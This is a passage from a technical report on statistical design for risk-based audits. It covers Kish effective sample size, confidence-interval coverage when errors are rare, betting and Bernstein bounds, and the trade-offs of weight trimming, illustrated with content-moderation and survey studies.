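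To set up a measurement for a new policy, a team decides how wide a confidence interval it can accept and converts that width into a required Kish size. It then runs a pilot with exponents of zero and one. Finally, it should choose the smallest exponent that yields enough violating items while keeping the Kish size above the requirement.

Dobi and colleagues tested the effect of the exponent on a synthetic population of 300,000 items, of which about 0.5% violated the policy. Most items had one to ten views, but a few had very many. Violating items usually had high scores and harmless ones low scores. For each exponent, they made 10,000 draws and repeated this 500 times. The variance-based sizes in the table are calculated from their reported interval widths, relative to a uniform sample of views.

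| Score exponent | Violating share of sample | Interval width (exponent 0 = 1) | Kish size | Variance-based size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 1.9% | 0.54 | 4,300 | 34,000 |
| 2 | about 5% | 0.46 | 800 | 47,000 |
| 4 | 20% | 1.6 | about 100 | 4,100 |

Raising the exponent from zero to one narrowed the intervals by about 46%, and raising it to two narrowed them by roughly another 15%. Over the same range, the Kish size fell to 8% of the sample. At an exponent of four, the Kish size was about 1% of the sample and the intervals were 2.9 times as wide as at one. The drop in Kish size correctly indicated a loss of precision at four, but the Kish size had also dropped at one and two, where precision was improving.

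This result does not fit Pinterest's planning rule, which assumes that interval width is inversely proportional to the square root of the Kish size. Dobi and colleagues describe this as an approximation for weights that do not vary too much. Under the rule, raising the exponent from zero to one should have made the intervals about 50% wider. A team that followed it would buy more than twice as many labels to make up for a loss of precision that did not occur.

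The failure at an exponent of four comes more from harmless items than from violating ones. Pinterest uses the ratio estimate, which divides by the sum of the sampled weights (here multiplied by views). A harmless item with a score near zero has a huge weight, so the denominator jumps if that item is sampled. Dobi and colleagues also describe a version that divides by the known number of views instead. The published settings imply that, in this simulation, that version would have given intervals roughly half as wide at an exponent of four as at one, because violating items almost never had very low scores. Real violating items sometimes do, and sampling one would add a huge weight to the numerator even if the denominator is known.

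In the experiment with damaged scores, Kish's formula did not reflect a real loss of precision. With the exponent at one, moderate damage widened the intervals by 27%, but the Kish size stayed at 43% of the sample. Severe damage widened them by 63%, yet the Kish size rose to 49%. Measured by variance, the 10,000 draws were equivalent to about 34,000 uniform draws before the damage, 21,000 under moderate damage and 13,000 under severe damage. The Kish size depends on how the scores are spread across all items, and more than 99% of the items were harmless, so the violating items' loss of high scores has little effect on it. The violating share of the sample did fall, from 1.9% to 1.2% and then 0.8%, which is why Pinterest's dashboards show the number of violating items next to the Kish size.

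### Diagnostics that use the errors

The number of errors found is useful because it determines how precisely an audit can measure something rare. Elvira and colleagues illustrate this with a sample whose weights are all equal, so its Kish size equals the full sample size. As the event they estimate becomes rarer, the estimate's relative error grows without limit, but the Kish size stays the same. In the worked example, a uniform audit of 2,000 decisions finds about six errors. If errors were ten times rarer, the audit would usually find one or none, but its Kish size would still be 2,000.

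The organisation should also count errors separately in each band of scores, rather than rely on the total, and compare each count with the number of decisions that the band represents. The original audit finds about 190 errors, but nearly always they all come from the high-risk group. Finding no errors in 100 low-risk reviews is weak evidence that the 980,000 low-risk decisions contain few errors. Even if 1% of them were wrong, which would mean 9,800 errors, more than a third of audits would find no low-risk errors. The square-root rule increases the number of low-risk reviews to 1,675, but these find only 1.7 errors on average, and 19% of such audits still find no low-risk errors.

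A second check is how much of the estimate comes from the case that contributes most. *Advances in Importance Sampling* (2021) suggests a simpler, related measure, which is one divided by the largest share of the total weight that any case holds. That gives 102 for the original audit, which is close to the Kish size, but it also ignores the outcomes. Calculating the largest share among the errors alone is more informative. If the reviewers find one low-risk error, it accounts for 9,800 of an estimated 11,800 errors, or 83%, and readers should be told that the estimate depends mainly on one verdict.

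Elvira and colleagues propose a measure that combines the two checks by multiplying each weight by the size of the outcome before applying Kish's formula. For an error indicator, this means applying the formula only to the errors found:

$$n_E = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i y_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2 y_i}.$$

The result is roughly how many errors a uniform audit would need to find to reach the same relative precision. With 190 high-risk errors and one low-risk error, the result is 1.4.

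When an audit finds no low-risk error, though, the same measure is 190, and the largest single case accounts for only 0.5% of the estimate. Both checks therefore look excellent in the 90% of audits that miss the low-risk errors. For those audits, it is more useful to check how much one more error could change the result. A single low-risk error would add 9,800 to an estimate of about 2,000, or 585 to an estimate that averages 2,980 under the square-root rule.

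Pinterest's system repeatedly resamples the day's draws to see how much the estimate varies, and it flags days when a few heavily weighted violating items dominate. If the measurement triggers an alert, the language model relabels the sampled items, and policy experts examine the most influential violating ones before the company accepts the change as real. This guards against false alarms, since one mistaken label can shift the estimate a lot. However, rechecking only the items labelled as violating can lower the estimate but not raise it, so the random subsample that people recheck is still needed to find violating items that the model labelled as harmless.

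The variance-based size answers the original question most directly, but it requires the error rate in each group, and a single audit used to estimate those rates can again miss errors in the low-risk group. If the reviewers find 190 high-risk errors and no low-risk ones, the estimated low-risk variance is zero, and the audit appears to be as informative as more than 100,000 uniform reviews. If they also find one low-risk error, that estimate falls to about 120, while the true figure is 309.

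An organisation can instead calculate the variance-based size before the draw for a range of plausible low-risk error rates. The original audit is as informative as about 2,140 uniform reviews if the low-risk rate is 0.01%, 309 if it is 0.1% and 123 if it is 1%, while its Kish size is 104 in all three cases. Past audits can narrow the range, but only slowly. A year of monthly audits on the original plan would include 1,200 low-risk reviews, and if the low-risk rate were 0.1%, there would be a 30% chance that none of them found an error.

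## Does the confidence interval warn of the problem?

Audit reports usually express uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that should capture the true value in 95% of repeated audits. The interval's coverage is the share of audits in which it actually does. The usual interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. The standard error should show how much the estimate varies from audit to audit, but auditors have to calculate it from the same reviews as the estimate. An audit that misses the low-risk errors therefore also misses the evidence that its estimate is unreliable.

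### How the usual interval fails

When the organisation fixes the number of reviews in each group, the squared standard error is

$$\widehat{\operatorname{Var}}(\hat{T}) = \sum_g N_g^2\left(1-\frac{n_g}{N_g}\right)\frac{\hat{p}_g(1-\hat{p}_g)}{n_g-1},$$

where group $g$ has $N_g$ decisions and $n_g$ reviews, and $\hat{p}_g$ is the share of those reviews that found an error. If the reviewers in the example find no low-risk error, $\hat{p}_g$ is zero for the low-risk group and its term disappears. The standard error is then about 130 instead of 3,100. The audit reports about 2,000 errors, plus or minus 260, and the true total of 2,980 is far above the upper end.

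If the reviewers find one low-risk error, the audit's estimate is about 11,800 errors, plus or minus 19,200. This interval contains the true total, but it also contains zero. Reviewers find a low-risk error in only 9.5% of audits, so the nominal 95% interval contains the true total in about one audit in ten.

The same calculation for the other designs gives better but uneven results.

| Selection | Low-risk reviews | Audits that find no low-risk error | Coverage of the usual 95% interval |
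|---|---|---|---|
| Original audit | 100 | 90% | 10% |
| Proportional to error rate | 658 | 52% | 48% |
| Square-root rule | 1,675 | 19% | 85% |
| Uniform | about 1,960 | 14% | 93% |

Proportional and uniform selection have the same standard deviation but very different coverage. Under uniform selection, a high-risk error has the same weight as a low-risk one, so high-risk errors alone produce a fairly large standard error. Under proportional selection, high-risk errors have small weights, so the interval is narrow unless the audit finds a low-risk error. Even the square-root rule's interval is too narrow in most audits that find no low-risk error.

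The figure of 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, which weighted estimates follow only approximately. For a weighted prevalence, the approximation requires, roughly, that the largest weight be negligible compared with the total variation (*Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity*, 2020). In the original audit, a single low-risk error moves the estimate by 9,800, about three times the estimate's standard deviation.

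Bootstrapping, the repeated resampling that Pinterest's system applies to each day's draws, has the same problem. Resampling 100 correct decisions never produces a wrong one. *First-Crossing Reduction and Inference for No-Rescue Effects under Deterministic Rescue* (2026) simulates this with 1,000 observations and an average of half an event per sample. About 60% of the samples contained no event, and in those samples both the usual interval and the bootstrap interval had an upper limit of zero. Across all samples, each interval contained the true value only 39.5% of the time. Dobi and colleagues also report the usual interval for Pinterest's measurements, but neither method can reveal a heavily weighted violating item that the draw missed.

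An audit can also pass rules of thumb about sample size and still have an unreliable interval. *CleanScore* (2026), a paper on audits of AI benchmarks, tested the usual interval on a population where nonzero values were rare. The interval contained the true value in about 91% of 50-item audits and about 95% of audits once they reached 200 items. The paper recommends a more cautious interval when an audit has fewer than 200 items or fewer than 30 nonzero results. The original audit, with 2,000 reviews and about 190 errors, easily passes both tests, but it would fail if the organisation applied them to the low-risk group separately.

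### YouTube's simulations

Liu tested confidence intervals for YouTube's measurements in two simulations. The first used a toy population with a few score categories and divided the reviews among them to minimise the variance, so poor selection can't explain the results. Liu drew samples of 1,000 to 100,000 videos. In samples of 10,000, the low-risk category yielded 6.7 violating videos on average, which implies that about half of the 1,000-video samples contained none from that category. In those samples, the standard error was on average 40% too small. The problem was milder in samples of 10,000, but about a third of them had five or fewer violating videos from the low-risk category, and their standard errors were at least 9% too small.

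The corresponding shortfall in the original audit is 96%, because its low-risk group matters more to the total and gets far fewer reviews than it would under an optimal design.

The second simulation had five score bands and resembled YouTube's real measurements. Over 4,000 runs, Liu compared the usual interval with two alternatives that do not collapse when a band has no violating videos.

The Jeffreys interval is Bayesian, and its prior is equivalent to having already seen half a violating video and half a harmless one in each band. This is a mild assumption when violations are common, but not when they are rare and the weights are large. In the worked example, half an extra low-risk error would add about 4,900 errors to the estimate, five times the true number in that group.

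The Wilson interval contains the true rates that are consistent with the observed count, using a standard error calculated from each candidate rate instead of the observed one. For the 100 low-risk reviews, which found no errors, a true rate of 3.7% would give a standard error of 1.9 percentage points. The observed rate of zero would then be 1.96 standard errors below the true rate, so the upper limit is 3.7%. Liu used a stratified version, which combines the bands and adjusts the correction in each band to the width of the overall interval.

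The usual interval contained the true value too rarely until samples reached about 100,000 videos. When it missed, it was usually too low, because bands with no violating videos pulled the estimate down. The Jeffreys interval also contained the true value too rarely in small samples, but when it missed, it was too high. The stratified Wilson interval contained the true value slightly more often than the nominal 95%, and at about 25,000 videos its misses were split fairly evenly between too high and too low. Liu concluded that it works well for YouTube but warned that no method is best for every problem.

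Later comparisons also favour Wilson's method for a single uniform sample. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators* (2023) simulated an event with a probability of one in a million, in samples that contained five events on average. The usual interval contained the true probability 87% of the time, Wilson's 96% and the exact binomial interval 98%. *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (2021) compared four intervals and found that Wilson's needed the smallest sample to reach a given standard of coverage and precision. Both papers studied equally weighted cases, so their results do not show which interval is best for a risk-based audit.

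### What to report when no low-risk errors turn up

The simplest honest answer is an upper bound on the error rate in the low-risk group. If the true rate is $p$, the chance that $n$ randomly selected reviews find no error is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

With no errors in 100 low-risk reviews, the upper bound on the low-risk error rate is about 3%, or about 29,000 errors among the 980,000 low-risk decisions. The audit's data are therefore compatible with a total of about 31,000 errors, even though its reported estimate is 2,000, plus or minus 260. With no errors in 1,030 low-risk reviews, the bound would be 0.29%, or about 2,850 errors.

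Multiplying $3/n$ by the size of the group gives three times the weight of a reviewed decision. An organisation can therefore calculate the bound before it reviews anything. (This bound allows a 5% chance of error on one side. A two-sided interval that puts 2.5% at each end replaces the 3 with about 3.7.)

Dividing the low-risk decisions into many bands makes the problem worse. Suppose the organisation split its low-risk group into ten equal bands with ten reviews each and found no errors. The bound for each band would be about 26%, and the ten bounds would add up to about 254,000 errors instead of 29,000. Liu cites textbook advice that using more than about five to ten bands gains little.

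The organisation also needs an interval for all its decisions together. Bayer, Fay and Graubard (2022), in *Confidence Intervals for Prevalence Estimates from Complex Surveys with Imperfect Assays*, adapt one that Fay and Feuer had developed for disease rates. To get the upper limit, they act as if the sample contained one more case with the largest weight, $w_{\max}$. They then take the 97.5% point of a gamma distribution, a skewed distribution for positive quantities, with

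$$\text{mean} = \hat{T} + w_{\max}, \qquad \text{variance} = \sum_i \delta_i\, y_i\, w_i^2 + w_{\max}^2.$$

The lower limit uses the 2.5% point without the extra case. In the audit that finds 190 high-risk errors and no low-risk ones, the extra case raises the mean from 2,000 to 11,800, and the interval runs from about 1,700 to 37,000 errors. It contains the true total but is almost 70 times as wide as the usual interval.

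Bayer and colleagues compared this gamma interval with two others that survey statisticians had recommended for rare conditions. They simulated samples of 50 groups of 200 people and samples of 8,000 people with individual weights. Coverage of the two recommended intervals fell below 60% in the 50-group samples when only 0.5% of the population had the condition, the cases were concentrated among the people with the highest weights, and the weights' coefficient of variation was above 4 (it is about 4.3 in the original audit). The gamma interval kept its coverage in every scenario, but when the weights varied a lot it was often two or three times as wide as the others.

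The recommended intervals failed because they use an effective sample size calculated from the cases found. When an audit finds no low-risk error, that size is far too large. The Korn–Graubard interval, one of the two recommended, would then run from about 1,700 to 2,300 errors, which is hardly better than the usual interval. A method must therefore be designed for rare events and also allow for an unseen error with a large weight.

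That caution can make the interval much wider. Bayer and colleagues reanalysed a 2020 survey of undiagnosed coronavirus infections in the United States. For its 1,281 Hispanic participants, a version of the Korn–Graubard interval had an upper limit of 11.8%, while the gamma version's was 20.0%. They thought the narrower interval might be reasonable there, because it had performed adequately in simulations with similar weights.

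### Intervals that hold at any sample size

The gamma interval performed well in simulations but relies on an approximation. Some other intervals have proven coverage of at least 95% at any sample size, however rare the errors are. The proofs require a known upper limit on any single observation, and in a weighted audit the largest possible weight sets that limit.

To see how, treat each of the $n$ reviews as a separate draw from all $N$ decisions. Let $Z_t$ be zero if review $t$ finds no error and $n w/N$ if it finds an error with weight $w$. The average of the $Z_t$ is the estimated error rate, and each $Z_t$ lies between 0 and

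$$c = \frac{n\,w_{\max}}{N}.$$

Under uniform selection, $c$ is 1. In the original audit it is 19.6, although the quantity being estimated is about 0.003.

Hoeffding's inequality, the oldest such method, uses only this range. Its 95% upper limit is the estimate plus $c\sqrt{\ln(20)/(2n)}$, which adds 54 percentage points in the original audit. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), a paper on experiments on the inner workings of AI models, notes that multiplying by the largest weight, $c$, can make targeted sampling slower than uniform sampling.

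Empirical Bernstein bounds use the observed variance $\hat{V}$ of the $Z_t$ as well. In Maurer and Pontil's version, the 95% upper limit is

$$\bar{Z} + \sqrt{\frac{2\hat{V}\ln 40}{n}} + \frac{7c\ln 40}{3(n-1)}.$$

The middle term resembles the usual margin of error and, like it, becomes misleadingly small when the audit finds no low-risk error. The last term protects against this because it depends on the largest possible weight, not on what the reviewers found. In the original audit, it adds 8.4 percentage points, or about 84,000 errors.

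*Distribution-Free Selection of Low-Risk Oncology Patients for Survival Beyond a Time Horizon* (2025) applies this bound to weighted patient data when very few patients are selected. It suggests that in practice the limit can come from the largest weight in the sample after capping extreme ones. An audit should instead take the limit from its selection rule, since the most heavily weighted decisions may be missing from the sample. (Capping weights after the draw also changes what the audit estimates.)

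Betting methods usually give tighter limits. To test whether the error rate could be as high as $m$, imagine a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets before each review that the rate is lower. After review $t$, the gambler's wealth is

$$W_t = W_{t-1}\bigl(1+\lambda_t(m-Z_t)\bigr),$$

where $\lambda_t$ is the stake. If the rate really is $m$, the bets are fair, and a theorem known as Ville's inequality puts the chance of ever reaching 20 dollars at no more than 5%. If the gambler does reach 20 dollars, the auditor rejects $m$. The upper limit is the highest rate that survives. Because the 5% applies to the whole sequence of bets, the auditor can check the result after every review and stop at any time.

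The gambler may not go into debt, so the stake can't exceed $1/(c-m)$. A large possible weight therefore keeps the bets small, and the gambler's wealth grows slowly. If no review finds an error and the gambler always stakes the maximum, the gambler rejects every rate above $c(1-0.05^{1/n})$. This is about $3c/n$, which corresponds to three times the largest weight, the same as the simple bound for a group with no errors. But a gambler who stakes the maximum would lose everything on one low-risk error, so practical methods stake less. Halving the stake roughly doubles the upper limit in an audit that finds no low-risk error.

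The table gives one-sided 95% upper limits for two audits of 2,000 decisions each. Both audits found no errors among the low-risk cases, and both gave an estimate of 2,000 errors. The second audit reviewed 970 high-risk and 1,030 low-risk cases, the split that results from choosing half the cases uniformly and half by the original plan.

| Method | 100 low-risk reviews | 1,030 low-risk reviews |
|---|---|---|
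| Largest weight | 9,800 | 951 |
| Usual interval | 2,200 | 2,300 |
| Gamma interval | 31,000 | 4,700 |
| Betting, maximum stake | 31,000 | 4,900 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 87,000 | 10,700 |
| Hoeffding | 538,000 | 54,000 |

Only the usual interval excludes the true total of 2,980. The choice among the others matters a great deal, but cutting the largest weight to a tenth lowers each one's limit by a factor of six to ten.

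Published comparisons agree on the ranking of the methods. *STaR-Bets* (2025) attributes the looseness of empirical Bernstein bounds in small samples to the precision lost by using a simple formula. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) develops all three kinds of interval for auditors estimating what fraction of a company's reported money is misstated. In its simulations with 200 transactions, betting always gave the narrowest intervals. Empirical Bernstein intervals were narrower than Hoeffding intervals when many transactions were large, and wider when few were.

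Shekhar and colleagues also considered how to select transactions. Selecting them in proportion to their value keeps the range of the weighted observations as small as possible, which permits the largest bets. When every decision counts equally, as in the worked example, this rule is the same as uniform selection. Selecting in proportion to value times predicted misstatement worked even better when every prediction was within 10% of the truth. Without such a guarantee, the bets must allow for the worst case, and the intervals can become very wide. Shekhar and colleagues therefore recommend that, when predictions are uncertain, auditors select in proportion to value and use the predictions only to correct the estimate.

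Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026) tested these ideas in *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* on four datasets of labelled images, wildlife records and text. Their method corrects the estimate using predictions, and selects records by mixing uniform selection with an estimated version of Neyman's allocation. They counted the reviews needed to estimate the share of wrong labels to within two percentage points, with 95.5% confidence at any stopping time. The table shows medians over 100 runs.

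| Method | Kenyan wildlife | CIFAR-10N images | ReImageNet images | CleanCoNLL text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, mixed selection | 603 | 790 | 1,394 | 281 |
| Lin and colleagues, uniform selection | 814 | 980 | 1,539 | 293 |
| Shekhar and colleagues, proportional to predicted error | over 5,000 | over 5,000 | 1,671 | 1,575 |

The last row shows how badly purely risk-based selection can do when the interval has to be valid. Mixing does not explain the whole difference, because the two methods also build their intervals differently. In the first two rows, which differ only in how they select records, risk-based selection with a uniform component saved between 4% and 26% of the reviews.

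The guarantee requires many extra reviews. On the ReImageNet and CleanCoNLL data, a uniform sample with the usual interval would need 748 and 119 reviews respectively, at most about half as many as the best method of Lin and colleagues, although that calculation assumes that the auditor already knows the true variance. A margin of two percentage points is also nearly seven times the error rate in the worked example, so an audit of errors that rare would need a much smaller one.

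Guarantees about catching errors depend on the largest weight too. The system of Gibbs and colleagues aims to keep the share of errors that escape review close to a chosen target. The proven limit on its deviation from the target is

$$\frac{1/\eta + 1/\gamma}{n_T},$$

where $\gamma$ is the spot-check probability, $\eta$ controls how quickly the system adjusts its threshold, and $n_T$ is the expected number of errors. Since $1/\gamma$ is the weight of a spot-checked decision, a 1% spot-check probability contributes 100 to the numerator. With 2,980 errors, that part of the limit is 3.4 percentage points. With a tenth as many errors it is 34, too loose to be of much use, and Gibbs and colleagues propose a different measure of error for such cases.

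## Can large weights be cut after the sample is drawn?

Once an organisation has drawn its sample, it can no longer change which decisions it reviewed, but it can still change how much each one counts. Survey statisticians often lower the largest weights to a cap, which they call weight trimming. This keeps a single error from dominating the estimate, but it introduces bias. (Some papers also use "trimming" for a minimum chance of review that the organisation sets before the draw. That limits the weights without causing this bias.)

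### How trimming works

The organisation chooses a cap $c$ and replaces each weight $w_i$ with the smaller of $w_i$ and $c$. It can then drop the excess weight or spread it over the untrimmed weights, multiplying them by a constant so that the total stays the same. Chen, Elliott and colleagues (2017), in *Approaches to Improving Survey-Weighted Estimates*, describe spreading the excess as the standard procedure but note that users often skip that step.

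Suppose the organisation in the worked example sets a cap of 1,000. The weight of each of the 100 low-risk reviews falls from 9,800 to 1,000. The excess across these reviews is 880,000, or 88% of the total weight.

If the organisation drops the excess, an audit that finds one low-risk error gives an estimate of about 3,000 errors instead of 11,800. An audit that finds no low-risk error still gives about 2,000, so trimming changes the result in only 9.5% of audits. The average estimate falls to 2,100, which is 880 below the true total of 2,980, but the standard deviation falls from 3,100 to about 340. The root mean squared error combines the two:

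$$\sqrt{880^2 + 342^2} \approx 944.$$

The untrimmed estimate has no bias, so its root mean squared error equals its standard deviation, 3,100. Trimming reduces this error by more than two thirds.

If the excess weight of 880,000 is instead spread over the 1,900 high-risk reviews, their weights rise from 10.5 to 474, and the average estimate is about 90,000 errors, thirty times the true total. The ratio estimate, which divides by the sum of the trimmed weights, falls in between. The weighted errors average 2,100 and the trimmed weights add up to 120,000, so the estimated error rate is 1.75%, or 17,500 errors.

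### Why the bias can go either way

When the organisation drops the excess, a wrong decision with inclusion probability $\pi_i$ adds $\min(1/\pi_i,\, c)$ to the estimate if the draw picks it. On average it therefore contributes $\min(1,\, c\pi_i)$ instead of one, and the bias is

$$E[\hat{T}_c] - T = -\sum_{i:\,w_i>c} y_i\left(1-\frac{c}{w_i}\right).$$

With a cap of 1,000, each low-risk error counts on average as 1,000 / 9,800, or about a tenth of an error. The 980 low-risk errors together count as 100 on average, so the estimate omits the other 880.

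The sign of the bias depends on what the method assumes about the 880,000 decisions that the trimmed cases no longer represent. Dropping the excess amounts to assuming that all of them are correct. Spreading it amounts to assuming that they are wrong as often as the cases that receive the weight. Let $D$ be the excess, $p_L$ the error rate among the trimmed cases' group and $p_H$ the rate among the recipients'. Then

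$$\text{bias if dropped} = -D\,p_L, \qquad \text{bias if spread} = D\,(p_H-p_L).$$

These come to −880 and +87,120 errors. The ratio estimate multiplies all the trimmed weights by the same factor, about 8.3, which returns five sixths of the excess to the low-risk reviews. The high-risk reviews receive only about 147,000 of it, so the bias is about +14,500.

Spreading makes sense in a survey where the outcome is only weakly related to the weights. The recipients then resemble the trimmed cases, so $p_H$ is close to $p_L$ and the bias is small. In a risk-based audit, the recipients are the decisions the organisation singled out because they were likely to be wrong, so an auditor who copied the usual survey procedure would badly overstate the error rate.

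### Rules for the cap

Many rules use a multiple of the average or median weight. Van de Kerckhove, Mohadjer and Krenzke (2014), in *A Weight Trimming Approach to Achieve a Comparable Increase to Bias*, report that the multiple of the median is typically about 3 or 4. Another common rule takes the median plus four or five times the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. Van de Kerckhove and colleagues wanted to avoid trimming too many cases when weights vary a lot, so they multiplied the median by

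$$3.5\sqrt{1+\mathrm{CV}^2},$$

where the expression under the root is Kish's design effect.

A different approach limits how much one case can contribute to the sum of the squared weights, and so, roughly, to the variance. Potter and Zheng (2015), in *Methods and Issues in Trimming Extreme Weights in Sample Surveys*, describe a version that the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a US programme of school tests, used in the 1970s. Its cap is

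$$c = \sqrt{10\,\frac{\sum_i w_i^2}{n}}.$$

In a sample of 2,000, the rule limits each case to 0.5% of the sum of squares. Each low-risk review in the example accounts for about 1%, so the rule trims all of them.

For computer simulations that use weighted draws, Ionides (2008) proposed capping each weight at the average weight times the square root of the sample size. The cap rises as the sample grows, so the bias it introduces eventually disappears. Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, explain that the rule guarantees a finite variance even when the variance of the uncapped estimate is infinite.

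The table applies these rules once to the same 2,000 reviews.

| Rule | Cap | Average estimate, excess dropped | Average estimate, excess spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median plus 4 interquartile ranges | 10.5 | 2,000 | 99,900 |
| 3.5 times the median | 37 | 2,000 | 99,600 |
| Van de Kerckhove and colleagues | 161 | 2,020 | 98,400 |
| 3 times the average | 1,500 | 2,150 | 85,200 |
| Limit on one case's share | 6,930 | 2,690 | 31,400 |
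| Ionides | 22,400 | 2,980 | 2,980 |

Because 95% of the sampled weights are equal, the interquartile range is zero and the median describes only the high-risk group. The rules based on the median therefore remove nearly all of the low-risk group's influence. Ionides's cap is more than twice the largest weight, so it changes nothing. It would affect this audit only if the low-risk group had fewer than 44 reviews. Vehtari and colleagues found the same rule too severe in some simulations, so a cap that works in one setting may not suit another.

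None of these rules considers the outcomes. Frank Potter proposed in 1988 to try many caps and choose the one with the lowest estimated mean squared error. In the form that Chen and colleagues give, the estimate is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{MSE}}(c) = (\hat{T}_c-\hat{T})^2 - \widehat{\operatorname{Var}}(\hat{T}) + 2\,\widehat{\operatorname{Cov}}(\hat{T},\hat{T}_c).$$

The squared gap between the trimmed and untrimmed estimates includes chance variation in the untrimmed one, and the last two terms remove it.

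This search works badly in the example. If the reviewers find no low-risk error, and the organisation drops the excess, every cap above 10.5 gives the same estimate, so the search provides no basis for choosing one. If they find one such error, the formula reduces to $c^2$ plus a constant, so the search selects the lowest possible cap and the error contributes almost nothing to the estimate. *Model Averaging Methods for Weight Trimming* (Elliott, 2008) attributes an older version to Cox and McGrath. That version treats the untrimmed estimate as the truth and, with the same data, would choose a cap of about 4,900.

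A cap of about 890 minimises the mean squared error in the example, but finding it requires the true low-risk error rate. Even with this cap, the root mean squared error is about 943, only slightly below the 990 or so from ignoring the low-risk reviews. Nearly all of trimming's apparent gain comes from disregarding the low-risk group, which does little harm here only because that group contains fewer than a thousand errors.

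### Lower total error, but hidden mistakes

The argument for trimming is that an organisation sees only one audit at a time, so a small, steady bias can be better than a large random error. The trimmed estimate has a root mean squared error of 944, compared with 1,220 for a uniform audit of the same size.

The objection to trimming is that it discounts the errors the risk score missed, which are the ones a reliable audit most needs to detect. If these errors become more common, the bias grows, and it is hard to detect from the trimmed estimate. The table shows what happens as the low-risk error rate rises when weights are capped at 1,000 and the excess is dropped.

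| Low-risk error rate | True total | Average trimmed estimate | Root mean squared error, untrimmed | Root mean squared error, trimmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2,980 | 2,100 | 3,100 | 944 |
| 1% | 11,800 | 3,000 | 9,750 | 8,860 |
| 5% | 51,000 | 7,000 | 21,400 | 44,100 |

When the low-risk rate rises from 0.1% to 1%, the true total almost quadruples, but the average trimmed estimate rises by only 43%. When the excess is spread, the average estimate rises even less, from 90,100 to 91,000. The ratio estimate rises from 17,500 to 25,000 and remains far too high.

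At a low-risk rate of 1%, the trimmed estimate still has the lower root mean squared error. The untrimmed estimate is so noisy that this advantage lasts until the rate reaches about 1.2%. But the advantage matters little when both errors are about as large as the quantity the audit is meant to measure. A uniform audit would have a standard deviation of about 2,400 at that rate.

Trimming also makes confidence intervals much less reliable. At a low-risk rate of 1%, the usual interval around the untrimmed estimate contains the true total in about 63% of audits. With trimmed weights, fewer than one interval in a thousand contains it, because the smaller weights shrink the standard error and the interval doesn't account for bias.

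Repeating the audit reduces random error but not the bias from trimming. At the original rate of 0.1%, the average of 12 monthly estimates has a root mean squared error of about 890 with or without trimming, and over longer periods the untrimmed average is better. At 1%, the untrimmed average over a year has an error of about 2,800, while the trimmed average is still about 8,800 too low. An organisation that publishes a trimmed figure each month should therefore keep the original weights and use them to calculate its long-run average.

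### What comparisons found

Potter and Zheng tested trimming on 72,516 US census tracts, a population whose true values they knew. They drew 1,000 samples of 1,000 tracts each, selecting tracts in proportion to their number of residents, and estimated five quantities using four rules for capping the weights. The largest weight in a sample averaged 526 but once reached 12,864. The rules trimmed between 1 and 12 weights per sample, and the procedure spread the excess weight over the other tracts.

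| Quantity | Correlation with the weights | Change in mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Residents aged 45–64 | −0.67 | +203% to +299% |
| Residents aged 65 or over | −0.41 | +35% to +51% |
| Median household income | −0.14 | −3% to −4% |
| Median house value | −0.05 | −2% to −3% |
| Unemployed residents | 0.12 | −7% to −10% |

Trimming slightly improved the estimates of the last three quantities but made the estimate of the first much worse, although the average bias never exceeded 1% of the true value. The first quantity, the number of residents aged 45–64, closely follows a tract's population, so the untrimmed estimate was already very precise and even a small bias outweighed its random error. The share of 95% intervals that contained the true value fell from 94.7% to between 82.6% and 90.2%, depending on the trimming rule. Potter and Zheng advise statisticians to check, before trimming,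 whether the variation in the weights is doing harm.

Trimming may be unsafe in the worked example, even though errors have a correlation of only about −0.07 with the weights. Potter and Zheng cut at most about 1% of the weights, whereas the audit would have to cut the 100 weights that hold 98% of the total.

Chen and colleagues compared ten estimators in 23 artificial settings, each with a population of 20,000 and samples of 200. The settings differed in how the outcome related to the selection probability and in the number of outliers. The trimmed estimator capped weights at three times the average and spread the excess. It did well when the outcome was unrelated to selection, and in one setting where 5% of the units were outliers. Otherwise, it tended to have the same weaknesses as the ratio estimate it was based on. Chen and colleagues concluded that this kind of trimming is "seldom effective"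 against outliers when the aim is to estimate an average.

They also drew one sample of 200 Texas schools, in proportion to enrolment, to estimate the average number of pupils who received free lunches. The true figure was 325. The ordinary weighted estimate was 321, the ratio estimate was 372, and the trimmed estimate was 375, with an interval of 338 to 412 that excluded the true figure. The large weights belonged to small schools, which have few such pupils, so moving weight to larger schools raised the ratio estimate, which was already too high. A single sample proves little, but the bias has the same direction and cause as in the audit.

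Large education surveys trim weights routinely, though usually very little. The National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), which runs NAEP, uses trimming to reduce large weights that the sample design did not anticipate, according to its *School and Student Weight Trimming Adjustments for the 2014 Assessment*. NCES presumes that the lower variance more than makes up for the bias. Its *Trimming of Student Weights for the 2017 Assessment* explains that such weights generally arise when outdated enrolment figures give a school too small a chance of selection and adjustments for missing responses then increase its students' weights further. Trimming was still a standard step in *Weighting Procedures for the 2022 Assessment*, but *Trimming of School Base Weights for the 2022 Assessment* shows that only one school had its weight cut that year because of a large rise in enrolment.

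International surveys differ in whether they trim large weights. Van de Kerckhove and colleagues found that PISA, which tests 15-year-olds, capped school weights at about 3 times and student weights at about 4 times the weight that accurate records and full response would have produced. TIMSS, a survey of mathematics and science, did not trim. For PIAAC, a survey of adult skills, they repeated the weighting in 11 countries with their own rule, two common alternatives and no trimming. The samples ranged from about 5,000 to 7,600 people, and no rule trimmed the weights of more than 85 people in any country or removed more than 1.7% of the total weight. Average numeracy scores, which were roughly 250 to 280 points, changed by less than 0.1 points, and standard errors by less than 5%.

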